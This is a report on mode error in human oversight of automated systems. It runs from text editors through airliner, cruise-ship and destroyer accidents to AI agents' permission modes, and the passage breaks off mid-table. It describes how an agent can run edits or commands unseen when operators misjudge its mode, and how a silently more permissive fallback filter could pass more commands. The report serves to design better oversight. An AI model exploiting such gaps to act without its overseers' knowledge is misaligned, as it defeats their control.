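# Mode error in the oversight of autonomous AI: can operators tell what an agent may do without approval?

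## What a mode error is, and what counts as a mode in an AI agent

When caps lock is on, the letter keys produce capitals. Someone who has not noticed can press the right keys for a password and still fail to log in. Keyboards signal the state with a small light, but people easily overlook it, according to *Nonobvious Modes*, a section of the interface-design handbook *Designed for Use*.

A mode is a state of a system that determines how the system treats an input or an action. Caps lock is an example. A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would have been right in the mode the person believed was active but is wrong in the actual one, such as typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on. Researchers first described such errors in people using text editors, and later found them in airliners, ships and cars. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking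 actions through software tools, now have modes too. An agent's mode determines what it may do without a person's approval, so anyone who is wrong about the mode is also wrong about what the agent may be doing unsupervised.

### Errors at the keyboard

The term *mode error* comes from early text editors, in which the same keys typed letters in text mode and gave the editor commands in command mode. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman sorted roughly 1,000 everyday errors by where they arose between intention and movement. Norman defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Many slips are failures of habit or memory, as when a driver means to stop at the fish store but follows the usual route and arrives home without fish.

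Mode errors are slightly unusual members of that group. The typist forms a sensible intention, chooses keystrokes that would fulfil it and types them correctly, but has misclassified the situation. The damage can be large. Norman reported that in one experimental editor, trying to insert the word "edit" while the system was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and then the ability to undo the loss.

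Norman's category of mode error included cases without a machine, such as a man who reached up to remove his glasses when he was not wearing any. The narrower sense used from here on requires a machine with at least two states. Besides the text editor, Norman named digital watches and aircraft autopilots as devices whose buttons or displays change their meaning with the mode.

"Slip" may be the wrong word for a mode error. In *Behind Human Error*, a review of research on error in complex systems, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) objected that the person has lost track of the device's state, which is a failure to assess the situation as well as a failure to carry out an intention. The typist pressed the intended keys, so more care over the keystrokes would not have saved the manuscript, but better information about the editor's state might have. Woods and colleagues also insisted that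 a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

Jef Raskin, who began the Macintosh project at Apple, included the user's attention in his definition of a mode. Under his definition, as given in *Modes*, a page of DePaul University course notes, an interface is modal with respect to a given gesture, such as a key press, when the interface's current state is not the user's "locus of attention" and the interface will respond to the gesture in one of several ways depending on that state. Caps lock is therefore not a mode for someone who has just pressed it to type a heading and is still thinking about it, but it becomes one when their attention moves to the wording.

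The first condition explains why a mode indicator (the text, symbol, light or sound that signals which mode is active) can work perfectly and still fail to prevent errors. Guido van Rossum (2003), reviewing Raskin's book *The Humane Interface*, applied the point to the text editor vi, where typing an "x" inserts the letter in one mode and erases a character in another. Its successor, vim, displays the mode, but the terminal version does so at the bottom of the screen, while the user is looking at the place where the text goes in. After a few seconds' distraction, the user starts typing in the wrong mode. Van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, admitted to having done this many times.

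Raskin acknowledged in *Modes*, the book's section on the subject, that even interface professionals had disagreed about what constitutes a mode. His own definition is awkward for studying oversight because it makes the existence of a mode depend on what the user is paying attention to, so two people at the same screen could face different numbers of modes. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, defined a mode as the system's manner of behavior. That is a more useful starting point here because it separates the machine's state from the person's knowledge of it, and one can then ask how often that knowledge is wrong. Raskin's attention condition still helps explain those errors. It also led him to a remedy, a mode that lasts only while the user holds down a key.

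### When the machine works and the person watches

Unlike a text editor, which does nothing until someone types, an autopilot flies the aircraft for hours. The pilot's job has become supervisory control, in which an automated system does the continuous work while a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when necessary. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who co-wrote *Behind Human Error*, ran simulator experiments with airline pilots and concluded that the old idea of mode error no longer covered the problems people were having.

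They reason that with a device that only reacts to input, a person must do something for things to go wrong, such as press the wrong key or give the wrong command. Psychologists call this an error of commission. But an automated system, once in a mode, can carry out a long sequence of tasks with no further commands. If it is in the wrong mode, the operator (the person who oversees the system, whether pilot, driver or user of an AI agent) can make an error of omission by failing to notice or intervene. The results of a wrong setting may take a long time to show, so the operator may get no early warning.

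A word processor's mode changed when the user changed it, but in the automated cockpits that Woods and colleagues described, a mode could also change when the aircraft reached an altitude the crew had programmed earlier, or when the system switched modes to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. A change made by the system or by circumstances, without a direct command from the operator, is an indirect mode change. Such changes make it unreliable to track the mode by remembering the last button pressed, which is the simplest method.

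Operators therefore need mode awareness, which means knowing which mode is active, what it does, and what will change it. Degani and colleagues described three corresponding errors: people misidentify the current mode, they know the mode but have trouble understanding how the machine behaves in it, or they cannot predict what the next mode change will bring. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997), a study of mode errors in consumer products, gives a harmless example of misidentification with a universal television remote. The viewer sets the remote to control the video recorder, starts a film, then presses "mute" when the telephone rings. Nothing happens, because "mute" is a television command, and neither a display nor the position of the buttons shows which device the remote is controlling.

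Degani met a less harmless case while driving on a highway one rainy night. Traffic was moving at about 40 miles per hour, and he set the cruise control to hold that speed. When traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, overriding the system, and drove at 60 for about 10 miles. By then he had forgotten about the cruise control, and the car had no indicator to remind him. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down. When it slowed to just below 40, the cruise control unexpectedly took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which happened to be empty.

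The driver's mistake on the ramp was failing to switch off the cruise control. Andre and Degani showed that knowing how cruise control works would not have been enough. They argued that to predict what a machine will do next, a person needs an accurate model of its states and the transitions between them, a view of the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to keep track of the current state. They also required that the display alone be enough to track the state, without relying on memory. This car failed that requirement because its controls looked the same whether the cruise control was merely on or was holding a stored speed of 40, ready to resume it. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from the controls what the car would do when he took his foot off the pedal, so training could not have solved the problem.

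Degani and colleagues noted that a complex system consists of several subsystems, each with its own modes, so its status at any moment is a vector, a list of all the active modes. Three subsystems with four modes each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations of modes. A single word on a display may describe only one of the active modes.

### Agents, prompts and levels of autonomy

Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's behalf, are already widely used. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys in which developers were asked about AI agents. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% said they used them, and in a smaller survey in April 2026, 59% did. In a typical case the paper describes, the agent stops midway through a task and requests permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system)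 or modify the code, and the developer approves or rejects it. An approval prompt is a request of this kind, which asks a person to accept or refuse one action before it runs.

Answering a prompt for every action takes time, so some agents offer permission modes, settings that determine which actions the agent may take without asking a person first. These are modes in the full sense of the word, but they govern the agent's proposed actions, whereas a text editor's modes govern the user's keystrokes. The same shell command runs at once under one setting and waits for approval under another, and the user may be giving no input at the time. Raskin's second condition refers to the user's gestures, so it has to be broadened to cover the agent's actions. His first, that the user's attention is not on the current mode, is easily met, since people often hand a task to an agent so that they can attend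 to something else.

An agent can cause harm beyond writing bad code. Wu and colleagues point out that running a command can delete data and reading a file can expose secrets, and that neither effect need leave a trace in the code the agent delivers. A developer who carefully reviews the finished work may therefore miss both.

One way to describe how much an agent may do alone is by its user's role. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. They treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from capability, so a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. They illustrate this with a research task on generative AI in the United States, keeping the model, tools and request constant and varying only the user's role.

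At the lowest level the user is an *operator* (in a narrower sense than the general one given earlier), who plans and directs the work while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report on demand. A *collaborator* divides a plan with the agent, works alongside it and can take over any part. A *consultant* gives feedback and direction, and can pause the agent or request changes, but may be unable to take over the work directly. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a credential such as a password, or requires consent for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

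The scheme is clear enough on paper, but people may find it hard to apply. Wu and colleagues piloted a question based on the five roles for their developer survey, with three people who thought aloud as they answered. The participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale running from close human supervision to independent work. Three people's responses to a questionnaire are weak evidence of what an operator would understand in the middle of a task, but designers should still test these role names before using them as on-screen mode indicators.

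Even with better wording, the levels would be an incomplete guide to modes, because knowing an agent's level is not enough to predict how it will handle a particular action. In the approver example, the user can specify beforehand which actions require approval, so two agents at that level may treat the same command differently. Feng and colleagues also leave open how an agent can reliably recognize which actions are consequential enough to need consent.

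### The allowed set

For oversight, then, the level matters less than which actions will currently run without a person's approval. This report calls these actions the allowed set. The term and the following notation are new here. Let *A* be the actual allowed set and *B* the set the operator believes to be in force.

Suppose a coding agent can take five actions. It has a "research" mode, in which it may read files and download web pages without asking, and an "editing" mode, in which it may read files, edit them and run the project's tests. The operator believes the agent is in research mode, but it is in editing mode.

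| Action | In *A* (actual) | In *B* (believed) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Yes | Yes | It runs, as the operator expects |
| Edit a file | Yes | No | It runs, though the operator expects a prompt |
| Run the tests | Yes | No | It runs, though the operator expects a prompt |
| Download a web page | No | Yes | It waits for an approval that nobody knows is needed |
| Publish the code | No | No | A prompt appears, as the operator expects |

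Editing and testing belong to *A* but not to *B* (*A* \ *B*), so the agent does them without approval, though the operator expects to be asked. An operator who has gone to a meeting, trusting the agent to ask before any edit, commits an error of omission in Sarter and Woods's sense. Downloading belongs to *B* but not to *A* (*B* \ *A*), so the agent stops at a prompt, and an operator who returns an hour later finds the work barely begun.

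The stalled download is usually the less harmful of the two mistakes, and it is easier to discover because its prompt is still on the screen when someone next looks. An unexpected edit produces no prompt. The operator's only immediate clue is the absence of a question, which someone who isn't expecting an edit at that moment has no reason to notice.

Both kinds of surprise occur in this example because each mode allows something the other doesn't. Some products may instead order their modes so that each one allows everything the previous one does and more. A wrong belief about the mode then causes only one kind of surprise at a time. An operator who thinks the agent is in a more restrictive mode than it is will see actions run unannounced, and one who thinks it is in a more permissive mode than it is will see delays.

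The notation also separates knowing a mode's name from knowing what the mode permits. An operator who reads "editing" on the screen and assumes that tests still need approval has identified the mode correctly but still has *B* wrong. Five actions can form 2⁵ = 32 different allowed sets, and the operator has to recall the right one from the name. Norman's design rules of 1983 drew a similar distinction. As *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, a later compilation, summarizes them, feedback should make the system's state clear and, ideally, the available options too.

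*A* can also change while the mode's name stays the same. Suppose the operator answers a prompt by allowing all downloads for the rest of the session. *A* now includes downloading, but the screen still shows "editing". A colleague who knows the manual by heart and takes over the session that afternoon will wrongly expect a prompt before the agent downloads anything.

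## Airliner cockpits: what pilots knew about their autopilots

Airline pilots have worked for decades with modes that can change without a command. Sarter (2008), in *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, dated the first reports of mode errors on modern flight decks to the late 1980s. She blamed the errors on poor feedback, pilots' inadequate understanding of the automation, and the complexity of systems whose parts affect one another.

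Cockpits are a good test of whether a mode indicator is enough to tell operators which mode they are in. Pilots are trained, work in pairs, and have the indicator on the main display in front of them. If they often misjudge the mode, a developer who glances at an agent's status line may well do so too, although the developer probably has fewer modes to learn.

### How the modes work and change

The flight management system is a set of computers that can fly an airliner along a planned path. Pilots use a keyboard with a small screen to give it a whole route, with altitudes and speeds, which the autopilot can then follow without further input. They can also use a panel of knobs and buttons to give it single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, and choose a mode for reaching them. They tend to use the panel when air traffic control changes the plan at short notice.

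The system has separate modes for roll, pitch and thrust. The roll mode determines how the aircraft banks, for example to hold a heading or follow the route. The pitch mode determines what the autopilot tries to achieve by raising or lowering the nose, and the thrust mode determines what the engines do.

An aircraft's speed and height both depend on pitch and thrust, and autopilot modes use the two differently. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot uses pitch to hold a chosen rate of descent while the engines control the speed. In what Airbus calls open descent mode, the engines go to idle and the autopilot uses pitch to hold the speed, so the aircraft descends at whatever rate that requires. A pilot who confuses the two modes will misjudge how fast the aircraft will descend.

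A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). The mode indicator, or flight mode annunciator, shows them as abbreviations such as "HDG" for heading or "VS" for vertical speed. In one common layout, active modes appear in green, and armed modes, which will take over when some condition is met, appear in white beneath them.

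The most orderly indirect mode change is an armed mode taking over at a preset altitude, but protective changes can be more abrupt. If the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the airspeed drops, and the system switches to another mode to keep the airspeed safe. The rate of climb can then change sharply without anyone touching the controls.

Some mode changes are triggered by events outside the aircraft. In December 2007, a 737 captain reported that turbulence from another aircraft had knocked the autopilot out of the mode that was turning the plane to an assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

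The same input can also have different effects at different times. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, described how this contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, probably without realizing that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. Inside that margin, selecting a lower altitude also engaged open descent, which set the engines to idle. The crew discovered this only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

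### What pilots could predict

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 79% were still surprised, compared with fewer than half of those with more. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had had trouble with the automation had more reason to, so the percentages may be too high.

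The pilots' accounts are more useful than the percentages. They described 28 cases of uncommanded mode changes, most often the switch out of vertical speed mode discussed above. Six pilots had been unable to leave the automatic approach mode when they needed to, which is serious because it happens at low altitude and under time pressure.

The researchers also watched ten crews train for the 737-300. The pilots soon learned what the researchers called "recipes" for standard tasks, but had trouble when a situation didn't fit them. A pilot might correctly describe how the automatic throttle behaved during takeoff but be unable to apply this to an aborted takeoff.

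In the main experiment, 20 pilots each flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours' experience in automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built in events that required knowledge of the modes, and asked questions during quiet stretches. Few pilots had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route, but as a group they did much worse on questions about the modes.

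| What the pilots had to know | How the 20 pilots did |
|---|---|
| How to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Which mode indications to expect during takeoff | 5 named both of the important ones, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| When the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude, 8 knew only that it depended on altitude, 7 did not know or were wrong |
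| How to leave the approach mode during the final descent | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| What happens if a climb in vertical speed mode is too steep | 11 could not answer correctly |

Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle is still advancing the engines to takeoff power. If a pilot aborts the takeoff by pulling the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, the levers will move forward again while the aircraft is supposed to be stopping. In response to the takeoff question, only four pilots disconnected it unprompted, and one of them did so because he believed it was standard procedure, not because he knew the levers would otherwise move forward.

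The last row concerns an indirect mode change. All six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots got it wrong. The two groups differed little on most other questions. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Routine flying rarely exposes such gaps, because pilots can keep to the few modes they know well.

The experiment shows that a pilot can fly an aircraft for a thousand hours and still be unable to predict its next mode. The indicator shows which mode is active, but the pilot has to rely on memory for the rest of mode awareness. The results don't show how often pilots make mode errors in service, because the pilots in the experiment flew without a regular colleague who might have caught a mistake, and the researchers chose situations that earlier pilots had found difficult.

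### The descent towards Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the flight almost second by second. The captain had flown about 8,800 hours, but only 162 on the A320. The co-pilot had flown about 60 hours on it.

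The crew had planned to approach from the other direction but changed their plan when the controller warned of a delay. The new approach called for a steady descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, a figure the captain read out in his briefing.

A320 pilots could command a descent by entering either an angle in degrees, in flight path angle mode, or a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode. The button that switched between these modes also changed how the pilot steered left and right. Vertical speed was paired with heading, and flight path angle with track, the aircraft's actual path over the ground. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to track and flight path angle before turning towards the runway. The commission thought the captain might have delayed the switch because the controller was giving the crew headings to fly, and these were easier to follow in heading mode.

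Both modes used the same knob and the same small window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". The window also showed the active mode next to the number.

The aircraft began its descent at 18:19:39, and within about 20 seconds it was losing 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the intended rate. The crew were busy trying to line up with the approach path after turning too tightly. At 18:19:56, the co-pilot confirmed that the landing gear was down. By then the needle showing vertical speed had reached the end of its scale and turned amber, and it stayed that way until the crash.

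At 18:20:09, the captain noticed that the aircraft was flying too fast and extended the airbrakes, but he did not address the cause, which was the steep descent. Ten seconds later the aircraft was about 550 feet below the minimum altitude for its distance from the airport. The captain then mentioned watching the descent, but the co-pilot was reporting on their sideways position, and they went back to discussing that. At 18:20:36 an automatic voice announced "two hundred", the height in feet above the ground. The aircraft hit the mountain a second later, with the autopilot still engaged.

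That makes 58 seconds from the start of the descent to impact. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an accident summary by the US aviation regulator, gives about 45 seconds. It also notes that the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. French rules did not require one.

The commission concluded that vertical speed mode was "almost certainly" active, although the flight recorders did not store the mode and neither pilot mentioned it. It based this on how the autopilot had moved the nose. At the start of a descent, the A320's autopilot lowers the nose by a limited amount, then eases off as it nears its target, which leaves a small jolt in the recorded data. In simulations of vertical speed mode with a target of 3,300 feet per minute, the jolt came at about 2,250 feet per minute. In flight path angle mode, even with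 the steepest angle a pilot could select, the jolt came at about 1,965 and the descent rate never exceeded about 3,050. The flight recording matched the vertical speed simulations, with a jolt near 2,250 and a steady descent at 3,300.

The commission was much less certain why, and judged two explanations "quite probable". In one, the captain entered 3.3 degrees believing he was in flight path angle mode, because he had either forgotten to switch modes or pressed the wrong button, an identical one that changed the units of altitude. In the other, he knew the aircraft was in vertical speed mode and intended to stay in it, but dialed in the number from his briefing without thinking about its units. The commission judged an equipment fault "not very probable".

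Only the first of the likely explanations is a mode error. If the captain knew the mode but entered the wrong number, his entry would have been wrong even for the mode he believed was active, and he would have learned nothing new from a mode indicator.

Later accounts state the finding more firmly than the investigators did. According to the FAA summary, the investigators called the mix-up "highly probable". Rosenkrans quotes a research website on cockpit automation that presents the mistaken-mode explanation as the investigators' conclusion, when it was one of three hypotheses. The Commission of Investigation also wrote that it could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the layout of the controls and the accident. The Strasbourg accident is good evidence that a gross error can go unnoticed for nearly a minute in a well-equipped cockpit, but weaker evidence that mode confusion caused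 the error.

In tests before the A320 entered service, observers recorded 97 crew errors over 50 real flights and 20 simulated ones. None was a misunderstanding of the flight modes that they attributed to the cockpit's design. Instructors later saw pilots confuse the modes fairly often in training, though crews usually caught the mistake quickly. From reported incidents, the commission estimated that such errors went undetected for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours.

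At that rate, about 14 such errors would have occurred in the 1.4 million hours that A320s had flown by the end of 1992, but almost certainly none in 70 test flights. Similarly, a test of an AI agent's mode display on a few dozen people can reveal common confusions, but it is too small to reveal the rare ones that nobody catches in time.

### Unseen or not understood

Nobody knows whether the captain looked at the mode indicator. A more conspicuous indicator might have saved the flight if he didn't look at it, but might have helped little if he looked and didn't understand what it implied. Research since then has found both kinds of failure.

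Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, recorded the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator, which included events designed to challenge their handling of the automation. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode indicators. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice that the system had changed modes by itself. At other times they looked at the indicator but did not process it deeply enough to understand what the aircraft would do.

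When a mode changes, a green box appears briefly around the new mode on the display. Pilots still miss 30–40% of changes, according to the Boeing paper that Mumaw co-wrote and Rosenkrans quoted. The figure doesn't separate changes that matter from routine ones that a pilot expects and may see no need to check.

A simulator experiment reported in 1995 tested changes that did matter. According to Rosenkrans, the researchers caused changes in the vertical mode that the pilots had not commanded, and 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path, even though the indicator had displayed every change normally. The result doesn't show whether the pilots never saw the new mode or saw it and did not know how to respond.

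How a display signals a change affects whether pilots notice it. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed during the final descent. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice the failure, although they were looking at the display. People are poor at noticing when something disappears, which is also why a missing approval prompt is a weak clue to what an agent may do without approval.

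One remedy for missed changes is a signal that doesn't depend on where the pilot is looking. Designers had already tried sound and foot pedals with text editors. In *Good Vibrations*, a flight simulator study, Sklar and Sarter (1999) signaled unexpected mode changes with a visual indication, a vibration on the skin, or both. Participants detected more of the changes and responded faster when the signal included vibration, and the vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks.

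This is good evidence that many missed changes are a problem of attention, since the same people did better when a vibration signaled the change. But the vibration doesn't help a pilot who misunderstands the mode. Boeing's researchers found, for example, that some pilots wrongly believe every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan. A pilot who believes this can feel the vibration, read the new mode correctly and still expect the aircraft to level off at the wrong altitude.

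Pilots notice most mode changes, and a better signal can help them notice more. But a mode indicator is unreliable as the only protection against an unexpected change, and it can't make up for a pilot not knowing what a mode does.

### What training and redesign achieved

Training and experience help with the basics. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, five of the six trainees entered a new target and forgot to engage a mode that would act on it at least once. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. Experience helped much less in rare situations, so Sarter and Woods wanted pilots to keep practicing these after their initial course, and to learn how the modes fit together as well as the steps for each task.

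Regulators and industry groups also tried to change pilots' habits. Within a month of the Strasbourg crash, the French regulator had warned airlines about confusing the two descent modes and asked them to check that their crews' procedures protected against it, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew*. In the United States, an airline industry committee recommended in 1998 that pilots deliberately scan the mode indicator, not only after selecting a mode themselves. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, advises crews to call out every mode change. This gives the second pilot a chance to catch an error, but only if the first has noticed the change. The Strasbourg crew said nothing about the modes when the descent began.

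Better design and training have not solved the problem. Rosenkrans quoted a US working group of government and industry experts who acknowledged major improvements in both over the previous decade, but said that crews were still having difficulty with the automation. Sixteen years later, Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher and airline-rated pilot, wrote in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that airlines put tremendous effort into teaching the modes and the transitions between them, but that pilots still struggle to supervise the automation and to take over in time.

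Redesigning a display can remove a particular source of confusion. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus A320 displays began to show vertical speed in full, so that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-3300" instead of "-33". This was a good fix because it helps both a captain who has mistaken the mode and one who has dialed in "33" out of habit, the two likely explanations for the error. In either case, the captain sees a number that can't be an angle and can discover the mistake without reading the mode indicator.

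In 2006, US regulators revised their rule on autopilots for the first time since 1964. They now ask manufacturers to consider known sources of confusion, such as speed and heading knobs that feel alike. Their guidance also recommends alerting pilots when an armed mode becomes active, for instance with a box that flashes for ten seconds. This should help pilots notice mode changes they would otherwise overlook, though Rosenkrans gives no error rates from before and after the revision.

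Engineers can find some traps before anyone flies the aircraft. Researchers at NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins wrote a mathematical model of a simplified autopilot for a regional jet, then used software to search its possible combinations of modes and inputs. They found hidden modes, pilot commands that the system ignored, and unexpected ways of entering and leaving modes. A search like this can reach rare combinations that 70 test flights would miss, but it can't measure whether a pilot will understand the display.

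Boeing's designers went further and drew up a new system. It has seven modes instead of about 25, and the same ones are used for cruising, landing and taxiing. Instead of expecting pilots to memorize rules for each mode, the designers had the display describe what the aircraft is doing, in words such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". Pilots therefore no longer have to translate the name of a mode into the aircraft's behavior, a problem that a brighter light or a vibration doesn't solve. The system was still a proposal in 2008, and Rosenkrans reports no trials comparing it with existing cockpits. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to replace a label such as "editing" with a line stating that the agent can change files and run tests without asking.

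## Two ships whose crews were wrong about how they were being steered

Both ships had accidents although their steering machinery worked. Airline pilots have their mode indicator in front of them, but on the cruise ship Royal Majesty the only lasting sign of a crucial mode change was a pair of abbreviations on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. On the destroyer USS John S. McCain, several stations could take over the steering, and the sailor at the wheel did not know that another station had done so.

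### A cruise ship on estimated positions

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket Island at 22:25 the next day, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

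The ship's autopilot followed a programmed route and corrected for wind and current, using positions from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour of departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates each new position from the last known one and the ship's speed and heading. This mode is weaker because it ignores the sideways push of wind and current. The switch was an indirect mode change, like those in airliners.

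The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch's. It then displayed "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite solution, and "DR", for dead reckoning, and both stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage. But the screen measured only 3 inches by 3.5, the letters were much smaller than the normal status information, and the estimated coordinates looked exactly like satellite ones. The main console, where the officers spent most of their watch, showed no change. The receiver could also have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

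The officers read this screen every hour to copy its coordinates onto a paper chart. They testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them during their watches. The crew noticed the letters immediately after the grounding. One likely reason the officers had missed them is that the same letters had often appeared for a few minutes when the satellite signal was poor. The NTSB suggested that the officers had perhaps learned to pay little attention to them.

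The receiver also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not check the flag. Raytheon made the receiver and STN Atlas made the autopilot, and the industry's data format had no standard way to show that a receiver of this kind had switched to dead reckoning. Raytheon's designers labeled the data as GPS in both modes and relied on the flag to show the difference. STN Atlas's designers expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, so they did not program the autopilot to read the flag.

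As another safeguard, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate, compared it with the receiver's position, and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 meters. This comparison could catch errors while the receiver was using satellites. After the switch, both devices made the same calculation from the same speed and heading measurements, so they agreed however far the ship drifted, and the alarm stayed silent. The officers had come to rely on this alarm, which had usually sounded when the signal was poor.

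A receiver with no fallback would probably have been safer, because the fallback positions kept the autopilot's alarm from sounding. In tests after the accident, investigators cut off the speed and heading data as well as the satellite signal, and the receiver kept reporting its last position. A frozen position would have set off the alarm. At its usual 19 knots, the ship covers 200 meters in about 20 seconds, so the officers might have learned of the loose cable within a minute.

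The NTSB wrote that the crew failed to detect the problem for more than 34 hours, which is about the length of the whole voyage. The ship's automatic log shows a first interruption at 12:52 and the final loss of satellite data at 13:11, so the receiver had been estimating positions for about 33 hours when the ship grounded. By then the wind and sea had pushed the ship about 17 nautical miles west of its intended track, at an average of half a knot, which is slower than walking pace.

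### The checks that failed

Several checks should have exposed an error of that size. The captain required the officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the plots repeated the receiver's error. The radar display, which showed the ship on a map of its route, had the same weakness. When the captain looked at it that evening, the ship appeared to be within 200 meters of its track.

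Loran-C, a radio navigation system independent of the GPS receiver, gave the correct position at the grounding site. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, testified that he regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with a drift that had been building for more than a day. The NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate comparisons.

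A depth alarm could have warned the officers perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding. They normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 meters of water under the keel, but on this voyage it was still at zero, the setting for harbors.

The view from the bridge was also independent. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared in the right place at about the right time. Glare kept him from confirming it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. He took no action when lookouts reported red lights, which were on Nantucket, or when they reported blue and white water ahead. He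 had also reduced the radar's range to 6 miles, when a 12-mile range would have shown the island.

The NTSB named the second officer's poor conduct as part of the probable cause, along with the officers' overreliance on automation, inadequate training and the design of the system. But his false report also shows how much he trusted the display, because he explained away a missing buoy rather than doubt it.

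The NTSB recommended, among other things, alarms that sound until someone silences them and navigation systems that compare independent receivers. A continuous alarm would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. It might have worked less well over months of brief signal losses, since the crew already had a routine for handling the autopilot's alarm when the signal was poor. Near the coast, where Loran-C was accurate, comparing it with GPS works better because it detects drift whatever the cause.

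An AI agent could fall back just as quietly. If the program that screens its commands became unavailable and the agent switched to a simpler, more permissive filter, it could run more commands even though the operator had changed nothing. A summary written by the agent would be a weak check, like the hourly plot, if it relied on the same mistaken status. A separate record of which commands ran, and which filter passed them, would be a more independent check, closer to Loran-C.

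### A destroyer with five steering stations

The crew of the John S. McCain noticed a problem almost at once but misidentified it. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when the helmsman reported a loss of steering. The ships collided about three minutes later. The NTSB reported that the accident killed 10 of the destroyer's sailors, injured 48 and did over $100 million in damage to the destroyer. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* puts the damage at over $223 million.

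The crew could steer from five stations, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official investigation report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau. Three of them matter here. The helm had the steering wheel and could also control the engines. The lee helm, right beside it, could take over either job. Aft steering was an auxiliary station for emergencies.

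The steering system also had modes, which determined how control could move between stations. About 45 minutes before the trouble began, the captain had ordered a change to backup manual mode, in which any station could take over the steering without the controlling station's agreement. This is useful if a station stops working, but it removes a step at which the helmsman would have learned he was losing control.

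At about 05:19, the captain saw the helmsman struggling to hold the course while adjusting the speed. He ordered the lee helm to take over the engines and the helmsman to keep the steering. As the crew carried out the order, steering also moved to the lee helm.

| Time | Station with steering control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 05:19 | Helm | The captain orders the lee helm to take over the engines only |
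| About 05:20:40 | Lee helm | The steering moves as well, and nobody notices |
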